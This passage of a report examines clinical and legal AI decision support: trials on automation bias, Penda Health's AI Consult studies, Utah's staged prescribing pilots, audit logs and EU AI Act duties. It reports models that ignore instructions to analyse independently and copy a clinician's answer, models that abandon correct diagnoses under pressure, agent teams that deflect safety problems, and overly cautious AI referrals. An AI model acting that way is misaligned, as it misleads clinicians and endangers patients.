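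Another way to reduce automation bias is to have the doctor decide before seeing the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the others wrote down their answers first. The system could then show both groups a comparison of the two analyses, with criticism of each diagnosis.

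| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the clinician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between clinicians who saw the model's answer before giving their own and those who saw it after. The gap was 3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly, clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, which doesn't fit the advice that doctors should always answer first.

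The result may reflect how good the model was, because seeing its answer first makes a clinician more likely to follow it, which raises the average score if the model is usually right. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors, so we can't tell from the trial which order is safer when the model is wrong. Zewe reports that people in the skin disease study deferred more to the AI when its explanation came first. A hospital that puts the model first could therefore see better average results while making the model's wrong answers harder to catch.

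When the clinician went first, the model's later advice raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The improvements were also larger, adding 102 points in total, while the declines took away 13. The clinicians were grading their own reasoning against the model's during this step, so some of the benefit may have come from taking a second look.

Clinicians in the comparison could also correct the model. One pointed out that it had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold. The model immediately agreed, which was right in this case, but a model that agrees too easily may also accept incorrect objections.

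### A second opinion that repeats the first

A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some clinicians worked through the case first, then pasted it into the system along with their answers. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 comparable cases where the model had not seen the clinician's answers.

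This matters even if the doctor is usually right. Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug is safe for a patient, and gets 80% right. A model working alone gets 90% right, and its mistakes are independent of the doctor's. The table compares this model with one that copies the doctor's answer half the time. All the numbers are invented.

| | Independent model | Model that copies half of the time |
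|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the doctor when the doctor is right | 720 | 760 |
| Agrees with the doctor when the doctor is wrong | 20 | 110 |
| Disagrees with the doctor | 260 | 130 |
| Doctor's errors that the model challenges | 180 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Chance that the doctor is right when they agree | 97% | 87% |

The copying model leaves 110 of the doctor's errors unchallenged instead of 20, though it might seem more useful because it agrees with the doctor more often. The doctor can't tell a copied answer from an independent one, and will probably feel more confident after seeing either. In the trial, at least 96% of the clinicians in each group said that seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

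*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* measured the same behaviour in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases. The researchers gave each model the case alone, then with either an expert's reasoning or misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's reasoning made all 21 configurations more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain came from copying. The misleading reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for Gemini 3 Pro.

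The models also repeated misleading next steps that expert clinicians had rated as capable of causing death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one of 20 runs, and the most resistant configuration of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. A doctor who proposed such a step and then saw it in the model's plan could easily take the repetition as confirmation.

The researchers then reversed the roles and argued with the models about their diagnoses. Like the physicians' reliance rates, this measured how often the models accepted a correction when they were wrong and kept their diagnosis when they were right. GPT-4o accepted every correct argument when its diagnosis was wrong, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the argument favoured a plausible alternative. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted only about 27% of correct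 arguments. A model that rarely changes its diagnosis is more useful as an independent opinion, but it may disregard something only the doctor knows, such as what the patient said that morning.

These models' successors may behave differently, but the study found several remedies that aren't specific to one model. In the three models tested, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input, without reducing the benefit of expert input. It was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions. Another method was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

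The simplest remedy is to have the doctor and the model answer separately. The doctor records an answer, the software gives the model the case without that answer, and then it shows both side by side. This prevents the model from copying the doctor and gives the doctor a prior opinion to compare with the advice. It takes longer than reading a finished recommendation, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions where an error would be serious. None of these trials tested this exact arrangement against the alternatives.

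### Average benefit and missed errors

Most of these studies found that doctors do better with a model than without one, and that they accept many of its mistakes. Both can be true because the average depends largely on how often the model is right. In the CORA study, the change in accuracy is roughly

share where only CORA was right × adoption rate − share where only the physician was right × (1 − resistance rate).

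This gives 23.2% × 0.643 − 6.5% × 0.354, or a gain of about 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 because six physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. If physicians had accepted every piece of wrong advice (a resistance rate of zero), the gain would still have been about 8 points. A rise in average accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that review works.

Corrections outnumbered new errors by 110 to 23 in that study, or nearly five to one. Despite the higher accuracy, the system would still cause patients net harm if a new error did more than about five times as much harm as a correction did good. The study used exam-style questions and didn't measure severity, so it doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

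Hospitals can reduce missed errors by improving either the model or the review, and improving the model may help more. If a model makes 10,000 recommendations, 12.5% of them wrong, and reviewers stop a third of the errors, as in the CORA study, about 830 errors get through. Doubling the share that reviewers stop would reduce this to about 420. Lowering the model's error rate to 2% would reduce it to about 130, provided the reviewers stayed as alert as before. They may not, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

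Evaluators should therefore report results for cases where the model is wrong, as Chanda and colleagues recommend, alongside the average. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors needs to know the resistance rate for its own model and doctors.

### Experiments with lawyers and judges

The evidence in law is much thinner. No published trial seems to have measured how many errors practising lawyers or judges catch when they review deliberately flawed AI output. Existing experiments mostly measure the speed and quality of work done with AI, and most participants are students.

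*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. These results can help people decide whether to adopt a tool, but they don't show how often the students noticed GPT-4's errors.

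A later trial at the University of Minnesota comes closer, because in the last task students revised their own work with AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that about 100 upper-level students took part. Those with weak drafts often improved them, while some with strong drafts made them worse by accepting the AI's changes. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 20 minutes for the revision. The decline in some strong drafts looks like automation bias, but it could also reflect the time limit. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are rushed or tired.

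The same trial found no sign that using AI had made the students worse at reasoning on their own. Those who had used it to summarise legal sources did better on a later task that everyone did without AI. But the trial covered only a short period, and a lawyer who relies on AI summaries for years might lose the ability to spot a bad one.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to receive an AI assistant with training on that tool, the same assistant with general training on technology and law, or the general training alone. Judges trained on the tool were more likely to adopt it. Greater use could improve or worsen their judgments, depending partly on how well they recognise the assistant's mistakes.

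The medical results can't simply stand in for this missing evidence. A lawyer can look up a citation in a database, and an opposing lawyer has a reason to find the errors that remain. But a brief may contain dozens of citations, and its author wants them to support the argument. For a proper test, researchers could give practising lawyers Liu and colleagues' excerpts from appeals briefs, which contain planted errors, and set a normal deadline. They could then count how many errors the lawyers catch and how many correct citations they flag.

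## Testing decision support in practice and loosening review in stages

Even if reviewers caught every planted error, that wouldn't show that a tool improves decisions. Correct advice has no effect if the doctor already planned to do what it recommends, or reads it after the patient has gone home. In 2024, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, audited 100 visits in which clinicians had used an early version of its AI assistant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's reviewers gave 85 of the responses a 4 or 5 out of 5 and judged none of them unsafe. Yet clinicians used the assistant in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

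A trial can detect this kind of failure because it compares professionals who have the tool with professionals who don't. The result reflects ignored advice and lost time as well as the errors the tool prevents. Most of the physician trials described so far used written cases, so they couldn't measure patient outcomes. Two studies of Penda's assistant involved real patients.

### How AI Consult enters a visit

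Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. The first version of Penda's assistant, AI Consult, waited for them to click a button. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background of every visit:

1. The officer fills in a field of the patient's record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on to another field.
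2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, although she can still leave her decision unchanged.

In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a blood test showed anaemia, but the officer had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

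Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have shown without displaying them. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

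| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool, and treatment errors in more than half. Many of these errors were probably minor, or would do harm only later. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without the tool. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

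The benefit also depended on how clinicians used the tool. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then arranged coaching from colleagues and showed each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed near 40% in the other group.

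OpenAI paid for the study and selected the physicians on the panel, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Blinding the panel reduces the risk of bias, but the panel saw only the written record. If an alert prompts an officer to record the answer to a question she would have asked anyway, the visit gets a better rating although the care is the same. Ratings by model judges also showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings.

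### The 2026 randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made patient outcomes their main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers assigned officers rather than individual patients. An officer who used the tool for only some patients could have applied what she learned from it to the others.

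The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but these raw rates aren't directly comparable because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. Officers with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic but only 90 of the 675 at another. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect was probably between 13 fewer failures and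 one more per 1,000 patients. It's therefore unclear from the trial whether the tool had a modest benefit or none.

The panel also rated 2,000 visits and again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. More specific measures didn't show the same improvement. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These comparisons involved few patients, but they suggest that some of the higher ratings reflect fuller notes.

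The panel reviewed 1,000 responses that had triggered red alerts. It judged 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up with or without the best treatment. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke ten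 years later.

The comparison group may also have learned from the tool, since officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Some of the comparison group may have used AI Consult shortly before the trial, which began four days after the 2025 study ended.

A small effect on a rare event requires a very large trial. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of failure without and with the tool, a standard estimate is

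patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With 7.85, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1.5 times as many patients. The table shows the total for two groups after both steps.

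| Difference to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 32,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.8% | 220,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 160,000 |

The researchers designed their trial to detect the effect in the first row, a halving of the failure rate, and set a target of 9,000 patients to allow for some being lost to follow-up. That was an ambitious goal for a tool whose advice officers could ignore. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Penda has nearly half a million visits a year, and even the sample in the third row would require close to half of them.

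### Utah's staged pilots

When a trial of that size isn't practical, a regulator can limit how many patients are exposed to a system before anyone notices a problem. Utah does this through agreements that temporarily waive certain rules for a company in return for safeguards and reports. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four such pilots as of October 2026, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

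The Nolla pilot lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review), describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and disclaims state endorsement of the technology.

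Two earlier pilots cover only renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed.

| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals of 191 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs |
| Approval beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Review afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Second phase | Next 1,000 requests |
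| Later checks | Weekly sample | Random sample | Monthly random sample |

Doctronic's figure of 250 comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic's software confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and looks up the latest prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs before recommending renewal or referring the case to a physician.

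According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. Either that physician or a second one found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

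The 91% is more informative than the 97% because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. A fair test would also send the second physician some of the cases the first had approved. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Automation bias can raise the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI, and the American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. However, slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, so some disagreement is normal.

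To move on from the first stage of the Legion pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI and physicians to agree on more than 98% of requests, and the second stage requires more than 99%. With 250 requests, the first standard allows at most four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with the AI 3% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing.

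### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review the first 100 acne prescriptions and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Errors at that rate in 10,000 patients |
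|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 100 clean cases can't rule out a serious error rate of one in 34 patients. A single serious error among 500 cases would raise the limit for that row from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only a third, as in the CORA study, and find none in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as almost 9% (3.0% divided by one third). If they find none in 500 cases, it could be as high as about 1.8%. A regulator could estimate the reviewers' detection rate by adding a few deliberate errors to the cases they review before any prescription goes out.

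The first-stage record also reflects the combined work of the AI and the physician. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. A physician had to authorise every request, so the absence of harm is reassuring about that arrangement. How often physicians had to stop the AI, and how serious those cases were, is better evidence of what will happen when the AI acts first. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most.

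### What sampling misses

Suppose one patient in 500 has an unusual condition that makes a drug dangerous, and the AI always misses it. There is an 82% chance that none of the first 100 patients has the condition (0.998¹⁰⁰), and a 37% chance that none of the first 500 does, so the AI could easily reach the last stage with no recorded errors.

Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 at random. About two patients a week get the dangerous drug, and the sample has a 4% chance of including either of them. On average, the first case would appear in the sample after about 25 weeks, by which time about 50 patients would have received the drug. A random sample is good for estimating how common ordinary errors are, but a company also needs to look deliberately for dangerous ones. It could, for example, review every prescription for patients with several illnesses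 and only a sample of the rest.

Other errors are hard to recognise when they happen. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, warning that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Each renewal might look reasonable to a reviewer, because the harm comes from repeated renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), declined to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and noted that patients must also see a physician at regular intervals.

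Finding delayed harm requires following patients after the prescription. Doctronic has to report complaints and any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but a patient who goes to hospital may never tell the company. Penda follows up more actively by calling patients, though a call after eight or 14 days is too early for many chronic diseases. Linking prescriptions to later hospital and pharmacy records would find more of these cases. Showing whether the AI's patients did worse than others would still require a comparison group.

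### When the model changes

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. The 2025 Penda study used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, while the trial used the May 2025 release. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time, since performance depends on the model version and the patients. Their paper appeared in June 2026, more than a year after the release they tested. A model could easily be replaced before a trial with 220,000 patients ends.

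Smaller changes matter too. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have called many referrals overly cautious. This would help patients who were waiting unnecessarily, but the 91% agreement rate comes from the more cautious setting. The newly approved cases would be ones the AI previously referred as doubtful, where errors are probably more common.

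TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than at the start. Nolla's agreement requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal. How much this protects against scope creep depends on whether the proposal specifies the model and its settings.

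A company can keep some of its evidence after a model update. Suppose it has 500 reviewed cases without a serious error and runs the new version on the same records. If 20 decisions change, physicians can review those 20, and the earlier review still covers the other 480. But rerunning the saved cases doesn't make them any more likely to include a patient with a rare condition.

This test also works only if the system's input stays the same. Doctronic's AI interviews the patient, and a new version might leave out the question that revealed a side effect. Testing with the saved answers would hide that omission, because they include information the new version might never have obtained. To test the new interview, the company would need new patients, with a physician approving each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.

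## Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

No matter how carefully a company tests a system, some patients will be harmed. To find out why, a hospital safety officer, a regulator or an expert in a lawsuit may need to know what the model received, what it produced and what people did with the result. Most of this information is lost unless the software saves it at the time.

### A dosing error in the log

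Suppose the 80-year-old man who needed enoxaparin, the drug that slows clotting, had a serious bleed four days after his doctor accepted the dose of 60 mg every 12 hours. The table shows an invented record of the morning the doctor accepted that dose.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 08:05:00 | Laboratory adds a creatinine of 1.8 to the chart | What could the software have known? |
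| 09:12:03 | Exact model release, version 14 of the hospital's instructions, randomness setting | Which system gave the advice, and who else used it? |
| 09:12:03 | Input: man, 80, 60 kg, clot in a deep vein, creatinine 1.5 from nine days earlier | Which facts did the model have? |
| 09:12:04 | Saved copy of the dosing page from the drug's label | Was the source correct and current? |
| 09:12:09 | Output: 60 mg every 12 hours | What did the model recommend? |
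| 09:12:10 | Dose check: clearance 33, limit 30, passed | Why didn't the check stop it? |
| 09:14:40 | Screen: the dose, a green tick and "creatinine 1.5", with no date | What could the doctor see? |
| 09:14:58 | Doctor's name; she accepts the dose unchanged | Who decided, and what did she change? |

The model and the dose check both used the old creatinine value correctly. But the newer result had been in the chart for over an hour, so the fault is in the step that extracts values from the chart. The doctor's screen did not show the value's date, and she took 18 seconds to decide.

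If the software had saved only the output and the approval, the doctor would look like the only cause. The investigator also needs the times. If the laboratory had added the new result at 11:00, the advice would have been consistent with everything known when she accepted it, and the investigator would ask why nobody recalculated the dose afterwards. The version numbers also let the hospital look for other patients whose doses came from old results.

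appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging users' changes along with inputs, outputs and times. DLA Piper advises organisations to analyse cases in which people override the system. If doctors often lower the recommended dose for patients with weak kidneys, the hospital has a warning before anyone bleeds. The model's written reasoning is worth saving as a list of its assumptions, though it may not describe what caused the output.

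### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Saving the question and asking the model again is no substitute for this record, for several reasons:

- **Random sampling.** A model usually chooses each token partly at random. If it gives a wrong dose in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that ten reruns never produce it (0.95¹⁰). Turning the randomness off helps, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change a token and everything after it.
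- **Updates.** The developer may change the model without changing its name, and the hospital may edit its own instructions.
- **Retired versions.** Developers withdraw old models, so an investigation that starts two years later may have nothing to run.
- **Changed sources.** The guideline may have a new edition, and the chart now includes the bleed.

A rerun is still useful as an experiment if the same version of the model is available. The investigator could run the saved input 20 times with the old creatinine value of 1.5 and 20 times with the new value of 1.8. If the model recommends the higher dose every time with the old value and the lower dose every time with the new one, the old value very probably caused the error. She needs the complete input so that she can change only the creatinine value.

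### Detecting changes to the record

A hospital that expects a lawsuit has a motive to alter its records. Someone might add a date to the creatinine in the 09:14:40 entry, so that the doctor appears to have ignored it. Linked hashes can reveal this. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing one character produces an unrelated code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. The software links the entries by including each code in the calculation of the next:

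code for entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n*, code for entry *n* − 1).

After the edit, the text no longer matches its saved code. The person could recalculate that code, but would also have to recalculate every later one. If the hospital sends the latest code to an outside organisation every hour, a recalculated chain won't match the codes that the organisation already holds.

Linked hashes reveal only changes made after the outside organisation received a code. They can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the software never saved what was on the doctor's screen, the chain will still appear intact.

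### Privacy and legal privilege

A complete log contains a second copy of much of the patient's chart, so the hospital has to limit who can read it and delete it when the law requires. The hospital can delete text without breaking the chain of linked hashes if it stores the text separately and puts only the text's hash in the chain. It should add a random number to each text before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry, such as a creatinine value, and confirm the guess. After a deletion, a later investigator will find the hash but not the text.

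A lawyer's prompts may contain what her client told her in confidence and her own view of the weak points in the case. Legal privilege generally protects this material from the other side, but sharing it too widely can put that protection at risk. Her firm might therefore keep prompts and drafts in the client's file and separately log who opened each court opinion cited in the final brief. The firm could then use the log to help show that she had checked the citations, without revealing her strategy.

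### When several agents share the work

Suppose four agents handle the prescription. One reads the chart, one proposes a dose, one checks its safety and one coordinates the others. The log contains dozens of messages, and the later ones repeat the creatinine of 1.5 as an established fact. The investigator has to find where that value first appeared.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this problem. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering general questions, not medical or legal ones. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the decisive error in each failure, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

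A language model then looked for the same errors. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only about 9%, which is worse than guessing (about 12%). When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, it found the right step in 14.2%. The paper's summary attributes the 53.5% and 14.2% figures to "the best method", but they come from different methods.

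Results have improved since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called EMFA that works backwards:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible.
2. It traces which earlier information that step depended on.
3. It marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and separately looks for agents repeating themselves without progress.
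4. It selects up to four suspects and asks a model whether correcting each one would have saved the task.

The table compares EMFA with the best of the three original methods on each measure. All figures are percentages, and the methods did not have access to the correct answer to the task.

| | Guessing | Best original method | EMFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent, hand-built system | 12.0 | 53.4 | 74.1 |
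| Right step, hand-built system | 4.2 | 8.8 | 32.8 |
| Right agent, automatically built systems | 29.1 | 51.1 | 66.7 |
| Right step, automatically built systems | 19.1 | 16.6 | 50.0 |

EMFA can suggest where to look first, but it picks the wrong step at least half the time. It used GPT-4o and did worse with each of three newer open models, so a newer model doesn't automatically help. *DCFA* (2026) also notes that existing methods often do worse on long logs, and a hospital stay could produce a very long one.

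More complete logs also help developers find the cause of a failure. Who&When mostly records what the agents wrote, without the messages and instructions they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers can't reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 other failures with full records and measured the effect of removing parts of those records.

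| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's setup and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

In these tests, the model had the correct answer to the task, as an investigator often does after the event. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than from saving the inputs. An organisation that can't save everything should therefore start with the inputs.

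The two benchmarks also define the responsible agent differently. Under the Who&When definition, it would be the agent that read the old creatinine, because correcting that value would have prevented the overdose. Chen and colleagues hold a later agent responsible if its job was to catch the error and it failed to. Under their definition, the safety agent would be responsible if its instructions included checking the dates of results. If this rule were applied to people as well, the doctor would often be responsible, since she is the last one whose job is to check. An investigator should therefore report the whole chain of errors.

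Sometimes no agent in a team takes responsibility for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to check the safety of the whole system, and more likely to ignore or deflect problems. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification most reliably made teams behave like a single agent again.

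### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For the dosing tool, the provider would usually be a software company and the deployer would be the hospital.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
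|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Supply clear instructions and make the output possible to interpret |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
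| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in certain decisions to the people affected |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Other systems must log events relevant to risks and monitoring, which leaves room for interpretation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough. It proposes also recording handovers of authority, when a person checked the system, and who was responsible for the final decision. In the dosing case, this would mean saving the last two entries in the table as well as the model's output.

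The Act is also general about information and oversight. RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which is difficult when a creatinine result has no date. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes a duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

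Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both give six months as the minimum period for keeping logs, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months would be long enough for the bleed, but a wrong long-term prescription may take years to do visible harm. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, many companies have retention policies but can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

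Medical systems can be high-risk in two ways. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* describes the first, which covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. National Law Review includes medical devices in this group, so the dosing tool would qualify if it counts as a device that needs such an assessment. The second way covers uses listed in Annex III, including some decisions about access to public health services. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for a mammogram.

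Annex III covers tools that assist judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses a case and drafts the judgment. A law firm's own drafting tool therefore appears to fall outside this category.

A person's right to an explanation depends partly on which annex covers the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers only decisions that involve systems listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects. Deployers' duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is also limited to Annex III. If an Annex III system helped to exclude a woman from screening, she could therefore ask for an explanation. The man who bled would have no such right under Article 86 if his dosing tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

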